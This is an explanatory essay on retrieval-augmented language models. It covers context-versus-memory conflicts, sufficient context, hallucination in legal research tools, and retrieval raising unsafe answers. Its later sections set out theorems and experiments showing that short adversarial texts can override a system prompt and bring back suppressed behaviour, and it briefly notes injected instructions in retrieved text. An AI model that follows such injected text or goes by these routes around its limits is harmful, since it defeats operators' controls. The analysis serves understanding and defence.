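In *ClashEval*, several models rejected a large share of wrong documents. Newer models follow a contradictory statement almost every time in some tests and much less often in others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first condition, each question followed a sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In the second, the model answered the question first, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in percent, with obscure subjects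 before the arrow and famous ones after it.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge (all subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 94.6 → 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 98.7 | 95.3 → 71.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 → 97.3 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 → 72.0 | 84.6 → 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 → 94.0 | 64.4 → 43.4 | 70.8 |

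When the instructions told the models to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer almost every time. The wording of the instruction mattered more than anything else in the experiment. The second column shows a risk for assistants that search late. If the router assistant has already told a customer "ten seconds" from stored knowledge and then finds the manual page, its earlier answer is still in the context and can make it less likely to follow the page.

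Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about instructions. They first established how each model answered a question, then wrote passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One question concerned the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model attributed them to a boulder, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the gravity of Mars and the absurd one to a dance party. The model had to explain its reasoning and choose among four answers.

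When GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its belief. When it was told to use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that matched its belief, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not the pattern.

The task may explain the difference between the two experiments. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from one flat sentence. Sun and colleagues found that contradiction did little harm in a similar task, where the model copied a sentence out of the passage. It did more harm when the model had to paraphrase or draw a conclusion. If a customer asks how long to hold the reset button, the model can copy the number. If the customer asks whether a reset will erase their settings, the model may have to infer the answer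 from two paragraphs, and its stored knowledge about other routers is more likely to interfere.

Sun and colleagues also gave models two conflicting passages, one supporting the model's existing answer and one plausibly contradicting it, and expected them to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100, and none of the five smaller models did much better. Cloudflare's instruction to point out contradictions addresses this situation, but the models in this test were not given such an instruction.

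Even details that seem irrelevant can determine whether a model answers from the text it is given or from what it learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements like "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same fact. Larger models tended to keep their stored answer more often. Some smaller models appeared to follow the context only because they didn't know the answer, since they could not say who wrote the books in the test even without a false statement. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the use of stored answers by up to 95 percentage points in one model (the paper's abstract gives 80). One of the two wordings that produced the largest shift began "Of course, the capital of".

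Further training had no consistent effect either. Compared with the base versions, the instruction-following versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 models gave stored answers 20.9 points more often, while those of Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave them 12.7 points less often. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false statement made all 31 models more likely to accept it, by a median of 19 points. The largest of these models had 32 billion weights, so the exact figures may not hold for much larger commercial models. But a source test that uses only one phrasing of each question can give a very misleading result, and this probably applies to the larger models too.

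### Which components copy and which recall

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two main kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads carry information between tokens. As the model processes a token, each head passes on information from the earlier tokens it attends to most. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and researchers link much of a model's stored factual knowledge to them.

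Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, specialise in copying from the context. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the usual way to find them. Researchers hide an answer in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model about it. A head counts as copying a token if it gives its highest attention to that token in the hidden answer when the model writes the same token. Its score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies three out of four scores 0.75.

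This test misses a head that finds "fifteen" when the model is about to write "15". The paper therefore uses a second measure, which adds up the attention from the words of the question to the passage with the answer. According to *DySCO* (2026), researchers typically select only the top 1% to 2% of heads on this measure. These heads can also rerank passages in a retrieval system. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) selects 16 of them in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and ranks passages by how much attention each passage receives from the question in those heads.

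Other heads matter besides the copying heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) identifies "contextual heads", which control how much the model attends to relevant text overall. In a small Llama model, only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

Jeripity Venkata draws on ReDeEP, a method for detecting unsupported answers, to explain two ways an answer can depart from a document. The copying heads may attend to the right passage but fail to carry its content into the answer, or the feed-forward layers may add so much stored knowledge that it overrides what the heads copied.

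Switching off the attention heads that promote stored knowledge may not reliably make a model answer only from its context. Fouilhé and colleagues report earlier work in which the same head favoured the context in one conflict and stored knowledge in a slightly different one, and in which the effects of several such changes did not simply add up. In their own experiments, they measured the probability of each answer after every layer. In all the model families, the stored answer and the false one separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The outcome therefore seems to emerge gradually from many components.

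### Number, order and length

The correct page may still have little effect if it is retrieved with many others. Liu and colleagues, whose work *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarises, tested six models from 2023 and found that accuracy was highest when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the context. Accuracy fell by more than 30% when the information was in the middle. *The Cognitive Divergence* attributes this to a common way of encoding position, which weakens attention between distant tokens. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the beginning is further from the answer than the middle.

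Simple lookups have become easier for models. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), models found answers hidden at the start, middle and end of texts of up to 15,000 words, though they took much longer with long texts. Finding one conspicuous sentence is also easier than choosing among ten similar manual pages.

A longer context hurts a model's performance even when the added text contains no competing information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced irrelevant text with blank space. Most models did worse on most tasks as the context grew, regardless of where the evidence appeared, though closed models declined less than open ones. Moving the best passage to the end of the context may therefore help less than removing the weakest passages.

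Irrelevant text can come from the conversation as well as from the search. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) placed unrelated chat before a question, and all six models tested became less accurate. Most of the loss came within the first 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. But irrelevant text can affect different models in opposite ways. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. One model from the older Pythia family then accepted the false statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, while some Qwen3 and Ministral models became much less likely to accept it.

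Recent models can take in very long contexts, but their accuracy tends to drop before they reach the limit. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents in contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median drop in accuracy from the shorter context to the longer one was 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points, and one model lost nothing. In the longer context, most models also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. The study appeared in March 2026, so the strongest models released since then may do better.

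Adding passages raises the chance that the right one is among them. When Lewis and colleagues ran their search on FEVER, the first passage came from a correct article in 71% of cases, and at least one of the first ten did in 90%. In *ClashEval*, however, adding four similar documents to one correct document lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%, though GPT-4o's fell only from 94.1% to 92.2%. The extra documents also made both models less likely to adopt a wrong answer from an altered document.

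An operator might weigh the two effects with a rough calculation. Suppose the first passage is the right one 71% of the time, the first five include it 85% of the time, and the model never answers correctly without it. With Claude Opus's figures, one passage gives 0.71 × 93.9 ≈ 67% correct answers and five give 0.85 × 84.3 ≈ 72%. If the first five included the right passage only 78% of the time, Claude Opus would get about 66% right with five, slightly worse than with one. GPT-4o would still do better with five, at about 72%, so the router maker would have to choose the number of passages again whenever it changed models.

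## Whether retrieval keeps a model to its sources

The rough calculation for the router maker assumed that a model never answers correctly when the right passage is missing. In practice models sometimes do, because retrieval does not remove their stored knowledge. An instruction to answer only from the documents makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) told eleven models to use only the five passages supplied, then gave them random passages unrelated to the questions. A model that used only those passages would have got none of the 445 questions right. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium got 28.8% right and the largest Llama 2 model 21.1%, while GPT-4o got 2.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.9% and Llama 3 8B 0.3%. The models probably used stored knowledge more often than this, since the test counted only correct answers and stored knowledge can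 be wrong.

### How much retrieval helps

Given passages from a real search, ten of the eleven models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% of the same questions correctly. An and colleagues had kept only questions for which the search found the answer, so these scores measure how well the models can do when retrieval works.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, put 1,000 harmless questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models got 3.6% to 9.6% right without documents and 82.4% to 91.9% right with documents that included the answer. Accuracy fell to between 20.4% and 33.3% when the researchers mixed in distracting passages and limited how much of the text held the answer.

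Retrieval can add many correct answers while removing few wrong ones. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a small Mistral model questions that each require combining two to four facts. With retrieval, its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, but its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. Most of the gain came with a drop in the share of questions it declined, from 29.8% to 11.8%. On another set of questions, drawn from Wikipedia, wrong answers fell further, from 60.4% to 44.2%. Whether the model declines or answers wrongly matters to the router maker, because a customer who gets no answer can call the staff, but one who gets a wrong answer will probably act on it.

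### When the documents do not contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. Joren and colleagues therefore say that a question has "sufficient context" if and only if it has a plausible answer given the information in the context.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the web's "404" error its name. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains what the error means and why it occurs is not, although it is highly relevant. A single detail can make a passage sufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but it is enough if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

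The definition does not require A′ to be true, so a manual with a misprint can still be sufficient. This makes the definition usable in a live system, where nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

Joren and colleagues applied it automatically by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the context and one worked example. The model had to list the smaller questions that the main one depends on, answer them from the context, and give a verdict of 1 or 0. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators on 93% of 115 difficult cases, and on 87% without the worked example. Searching the context for the correct answer agreed with the annotators on 80.9%, and requires knowing that answer in advance.

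The annotators judged 63 of the 115 contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient. The table shows what five models did with each kind, in percent.

| Model | Sufficient: correct / declined / wrong | Insufficient: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
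| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Claude was rarely wrong when the documents held the answer, but it was wrong more than a third of the time when they did not. Newer models have replaced all five, and there were so few cases that a single answer changes a figure by about two percentage points. Still, an operator who requires a model to answer only from its sources would have to count the correct answers in the right-hand column as failures too. By that standard, GPT-4o failed in 38.5% of the cases where the documents were insufficient, and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed in 50%.

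On three larger question sets, Joren and colleagues found that the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. They attribute most of this to stored knowledge. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could succeed. In other cases the model supplied a missing link. One question was about who originally voiced the character in the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages described the game and mentioned that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game was about Mickey. Filling gaps this way is useful in a general assistant, but a router assistant that did it might assume that the R4 resets like an older model.

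The researchers also found that models decline to answer less often when they have documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is intended, since the documents made more questions answerable. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. They suggest that any added context makes a model more confident. But the 66.1% excludes questions with sufficient context, which may have been easier, so the documents probably raised the error rate by less than the difference between the two figures.

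### Getting a model to decline

An operator could block every answer for which the context is insufficient, but this would also block many correct ones. Joren and colleagues instead combined the verdict on the context with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency))

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and software fits a, b and c using questions with known answers. The system withholds an answer if P(wrong) is above a threshold that the operator chooses. With a lower threshold, the system gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer answers overall.

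Using the verdict on the context along with confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. Gemma gained most on the Wikipedia questions, at the strictest settings. On the questions that combine several facts, Gemma answered only 18.4% correctly overall, and the fitted value of c was zero, so the verdict added nothing. The method is a form of external check because a separate model judges the documents.

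Training the answering model to decline was less successful. The researchers fine-tuned the small Mistral model on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages. In one version, they replaced the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient context with "I don't know". On the questions that combine several facts, this version declined 2.2% of the time, compared with 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A version trained without any "I don't know" answers never declined, so the 400 examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the effect of the rest of the training.

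Similarly, Lei and colleagues' models refused fewer off-topic requests after training on a thousand refusals. Both experiments used a simple form of fine-tuning, and Joren and colleagues report that results varied greatly from one stage of training to the next. Better training might well work, but an operator can't count on a few thousand examples being enough.

### A test of legal research tools

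Lawyers need answers they can trace to a source, and companies have sold them retrieval tools that promise this. LexisNexis advertised linked citations that were "100% hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters described a source limit like the router maker's, saying that its Ask Practical Law AI returned information only from a library of more than 90,000 resources written and edited by lawyers.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Ask Practical Law AI, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and compared them with GPT-4 without retrieval. They publicly registered their 202 questions before running them so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on the place or date, for example because a court had overturned an earlier decision. Thirty were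 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer is misgrounded if it correctly says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted refusals and correct answers without a citation as incomplete. A second person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade in 85.4% of cases.

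The figures below are percentages. The last column follows from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Ask Practical Law AI drew on the narrowest set of documents and gave incomplete answers most often, but this did not make its remaining answers reliable. In one of them, it stated that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit, a group of southern states. It had found and cited the right article, but that article reported that the appeals court there had struck the ban down.

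The tools failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the documents the tool had retrieved, and found that some answers had more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis's and 61% of Westlaw's. One Westlaw answer was that a court had recognised players' property rights in an online game, but the court was only describing what the defendant had announced. Better search would probably have helped Lexis a good deal and Westlaw much less.

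These rates do not directly measure how often the tools failed to keep to their sources. Magesh and colleagues counted it as a hallucination when a tool faithfully reported a decision that a higher court had since overruled, although such an answer complies with a strict source limit. Such inapplicable sources contributed to 38% of Lexis's hallucinations. The questions were also deliberately hard, and the researchers do not claim that lawyers encounter errors this often in everyday use.

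All three retrieval tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI gave direct answers, those answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The retrieval tools did fairly well on questions with a false assumption. Lexis, for instance, corrected a mistaken premise about a filing deadline and cited the current law.

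### What citations add

A citation gives the reader a source to check, which is an advantage over an answer from stored knowledge, but it doesn't establish that the source supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool cited a real case by a different judge, so the link worked but the answer was wrong. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer can detect an invented case by looking it up but has to read a real one to find the error.

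A citation may not show where a sentence came from. Westlaw's tool sometimes based claims on overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the text first, added citations afterwards and left out cases that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. If so, the claims most likely to be wrong were the hardest to check. Users also had more to verify because Westlaw's answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis.

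*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must be real and must also support the exact claim for the right jurisdiction and date. The router maker would have a simpler version of this problem. It could require every answer to cite a page and use software to confirm that the page comes from the current R4 manual, but someone or something would still have to confirm that the page specifies fifteen seconds.

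### Legal tools since 2024

The Stanford test predates the successors to the tools it covered, LexisNexis's Protégé (released in January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (released that August), according to LLRX, a web journal on legal research. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three other legal tools and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 research questions. All four AI products were more accurate than the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites (2025). This suggests that specialised legal tools had little advantage over ChatGPT. But the comparison left out the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted, so it does not show whether Lexis or Westlaw had improved.

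Newer models alone have not reliably solved the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

The same paper cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count depends on how many people use AI and how carefully courts look, so it is not an error rate. It is also weak evidence about retrieval, because *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) found that reported incidents came largely from consumer chatbots rather than commercial research platforms. But commercial platforms have also been involved in such cases. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

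### Retrieval and harmful requests

Model developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and most operators rely on this training instead of writing that limit themselves. An and colleagues tested whether models still refuse when they are given retrieved text. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five passages from Wikipedia, and used a separate model to judge whether each answer was unsafe. With retrieval, the rate of unsafe answers rose clearly in eight of the eleven models.

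To check whether the harmful information came from Wikipedia, the researchers labelled a set of passages unsafe if two judge models agreed that at least one passage contained a harmful answer. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
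| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents had a large effect per question, but they were rare. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate works out as:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

So about 82% of its unsafe answers came with documents that the judges had passed as safe.

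An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. One document explained how to counter climate change denial, and the model used it to write a speech promoting denial. In other answers the model added unsafe material from its stored knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training covers plain questions, and that models answer requests to summarise sources because these look different enough from such questions. Even one passage could change a model's behaviour, and more passages generally made it worse.

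Gemma 7B seemed to be an exception only because it was poor at using documents. It declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, so some of its apparent safety came from false refusals. Retrieval did protect in one respect, since attack prompts developed against Llama 3 8B without documents mostly failed once the model had them.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested the explanations separately. They wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer and used 346 of them in four conditions: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the harmful answer the researchers were looking for.

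| Model | No documents | Answer included | On topic only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The results confirm that a model's safety without retrieval is a poor guide to its safety with retrieval. Every model gave harmful answers far more often when the documents supplied them, even though the documents were ordinary Wikipedia articles. Qwen ranked third of the five models for safety without documents and last with them.

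The effect of safe documents was much less general than An and colleagues' results suggest. The researchers also had three judge models rate each answer as harmful or not, and used the majority rating. With documents that were on topic but lacked the answer, the share of harmful answers rose clearly for Qwen and slightly for Phi, but for the other three models it stayed near or below the rate without documents. Random documents made every model safer, which counts against the idea that a longer context is enough to weaken a model's refusals.

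The two studies used different models and questions, so they do not directly contradict each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out requests for legal or medical advice and requests to write harmful material, such as the speech on climate change. An and colleagues' judges may also have rated some documents as safe that contained useful parts of an answer. Harm is difficult to judge, and the three judge models in the newer study agreed only moderately. None of the five models that study tested was a large commercial one.

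The results with random documents also show that retrieval can suppress stored knowledge. Gemma 3 gave the harmful answer to about a quarter of the questions without documents, but to only 2% with irrelevant documents. Models often declined because the documents lacked the information, without objecting to the request itself. An operator could easily mistake such a refusal for a safety measure, but the model may answer once someone adds the missing document.

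Retrieved text can also carry instructions, and a model may follow them as if they came from the operator or the customer. McCauley and colleagues' test showed this weakness for tool outputs as a whole, but not for document search separately. The risk depends heavily on who can write the documents. The router maker controls its own manuals, but if it also let the assistant search customer reviews or a public forum, anyone who posted there could put text into the model's context.

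## The argument that no prompt can guarantee a limit

A post on a public forum, a customer's message and the router maker's own instructions all reach the model as text in one context. This is the starting point for an argument that no system prompt can guarantee a limit, however well the operator writes it. A guarantee here means a bound that holds for every possible input. The argument has four premises:

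1. A prompt changes the probabilities of a model's answers but does not delete any of its abilities.
2. The customer's text acts on the model through the same channel as the operator's.
3. If an unwanted behaviour has any share in the model at all, suitable further text can make it likely.
4. The operator cannot test every input.

The conclusion is that no prompt gives a bound that holds for all inputs. If the first three premises are true, then for every prompt there is some input that defeats it. The fourth premise alone supports only the weaker claim that an operator could never rule out such an input by testing.

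### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put the third premise into mathematical form. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. Much as in the Bayesian account of prompting, they treat the model as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved (P₋) and one well-behaved (P₊):

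P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the share of the ill-behaved component before the model reads any prompt. The theorem assumes that:

- α is greater than zero;
- the ill-behaved component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before;
- the components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the ill-behaved component, each new sentence is likelier under that component than under the other, and the logarithm of the ratio averages more than β however much text precedes it.

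For any small ε, there is then a text after which the model's average score for its next sentence is below γ + ε. The theorem gives a sufficient length for this text, in sentences (with natural logarithms):

n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof starts with all texts of n sentences that the ill-behaved component might produce. The logarithm of P₋(text)/P₊(text) averages more than βn over these texts, so it must exceed βn for at least one of them. After that text, the model's score differs from the ill-behaved component's by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × e^(−βn), which is less than ε when n is the length given by the formula.

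From tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Take 24 and 10, with ε = 0.1:

n = (24 + 2.3 + 1.4) / 10 ≈ 2.8

Three sentences are enough. The table shows why, if each sentence multiplies the odds by exactly e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

| Sentences added | Odds, ill-behaved to well-behaved | Share of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|---|
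| 0 | 1 to 26 billion | 0.000000004% |
| 1 | 1 to 1.2 million | 0.00008% |
| 2 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% |

Training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would raise n only to about 3.5, which rounds up to four sentences. Across the estimates, the sufficient length ranges from two to seven sentences.

A further theorem covers models with a system prompt. If the prompt has m sentences, the sufficient length becomes:

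n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β) × m + (σ/β) × √(m/δ) + 1

β′ is an upper limit on how strongly an average well-behaved sentence favours the well-behaved component, σ measures how much this varies, and the result holds with probability 1 − δ. (The main text of the paper has log 1/δ where the proof gives log 1/ε.) For one behaviour, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 20, β′ at 30 and σ² at 50. With log 1/α at 24, and ε and δ both at 0.1, a system prompt of 20 sentences raises the sufficient length from 2 sentences to 38. A longer system prompt therefore helps, but only roughly in proportion to its length.

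This theorem treats the system prompt as a random sample of text from the well-behaved component. Real system prompts are instructions that someone has chosen and tested, so they may work better or worse than such a sample.

### Whether models contain such components

Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two components from a real model, so they used stand-ins: the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and a copy they had fine-tuned to behave badly on a measure of agreeableness. The chat model's behaviour turned negative after about three sentences of contrary text, close to the number predicted from their fitted values of α and β. This result supports the predicted pattern but does not establish that the chat model is a mixture of the kind the theorem requires.

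A wider set of tests supports the same conclusion. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted Bayesian formulas to models that developers had trained to follow instructions. In all their tests, the formulas accurately predicted when examples in the context would bring back behaviour that this training had suppressed. *Mission Impossible* (2024) also makes a statistical argument about safety training, but it assumes that such training leaves harmful material from earlier training in place, so it cannot count as evidence that the material remains.

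The router maker hardly needs such evidence for limiting the model's subjects. It wants to prevent ordinary helpfulness, such as writing a school essay, which the model's developer has no reason to train away.

However, the theorem does not quite fit limits on subject matter. It requires a component that behaves badly after any text, but a general assistant still answers router questions well. Applying the theorem to the router maker's case would mean considering only contexts that end with an out-of-domain request. This looks feasible, because the proof uses this requirement only for the text it constructs.

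Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

### Answers with a probability of zero

A model gives each token a score and turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each token's e^score by the sum of e^score over all tokens. Since e^score is always positive, every token has a probability above zero, and so does every finite answer. This proves little by itself, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ in every context would meet even the one-in-a-billion bound that Emde and colleagues discuss.

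Software can also set probabilities to zero before it picks a token. In nucleus sampling, it keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to reach a chosen total probability, such as 95%. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely token. If the router assistant gives "Sorry" a 97% probability as the first word of its reply to an essay request, either method guarantees that the reply begins with "Sorry". A prompt combined with truncated sampling can therefore rule out some answers in a given context, so the first premise is not strictly true.

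But the software removes whatever is unlikely in the current context, and a customer can change the context. Once the essay is the most likely continuation, truncation removes the refusal. Wolf and colleagues note that their constructed texts bring the whole model close to the ill-behaved component, so these sampling methods do not prevent the result.

Very short texts can have large effects on the next token. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested three models, the largest with 40 billion weights. They took the 75 most likely next tokens for a passage and tried to make each one the most likely by adding at most 10 tokens of text. They succeeded at least 85% of the time, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after adding four tokens or fewer. The models are old, and controlling one token is much easier than getting a whole essay past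 a refusal. The researchers also proved that a limited input cannot make a single attention head produce certain outputs, but this does not give a bound for a complete model.

### Whether the operator's text can count for more

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts a token into the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. They then consider an ideal observer who sees some of the model's numbers and guesses whether they came from the operator's text or the user's. If both are equally common, the observer's error rate is:

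error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, when the two sets of numbers have identical distributions, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. A distance of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1%, and only a distance of 1 gives no errors. The numbers that go into the model's first layer must overlap, since operators and customers use many of the same words. Pant and colleagues assume, without proving it, that the activations in later layers also overlap, though these also reflect a token's position and the markers around its message.

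Their main result is that a model that processes both kinds of text together cannot guarantee what they call semantic-faithful control, which requires two messages with the same meaning to lead to exactly the same probabilities of refusing, calling a tool and so on. This is stricter than what an operator needs. A model that refused one wording of the essay request with a probability of 99.9999% and another with 99.99999% would not meet the requirement, but most router companies would accept it.

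Training can also give the operator's text more influence than the customer's, as it seems to have done in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. This might reduce the theorem's β for text in customer messages. If β fell from 10 to 0.1 in the worked case, the sufficient length would rise from 3 sentences to 277, but a text that suffices would still exist.

For the theorem not to apply, the evidence from each sentence would have to shrink quickly as the text grew. If the first sentence contributed 10, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total would never reach 20. The worked case needs 27.7, so the theorem would guarantee nothing, however long the text. Wolf and colleagues show that their result can still hold if the decline is slower, with β falling as a power of the length. Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, but did not establish that it has a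 ceiling.

### Limits on length

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory be a safeguard. If the router maker used the 20-sentence system prompt from the earlier example and accepted at most 10 sentences from a customer, the 38-sentence text would not fit. But the theorem does not rule out shorter texts that also work. In the experiment on Llama 2, adding the model's default system prompt delayed the bad behaviour by only about one sentence.

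Customers can also spread their text over several messages. In Wolf and colleagues' theorem for conversations, this takes more text in total than a single message would, because the assistant's good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component. So the router maker would need to limit the length of the whole conversation as well as of each message.

A much stricter limit on what customers can enter could give a guarantee. Suppose the router maker replaced the text box with a menu of 200 questions and answered each in a fresh conversation, using greedy decoding and software that gives identical results each time. The company could then read all 200 answers before opening the service. However, customers could no longer describe a blinking light in their own words.

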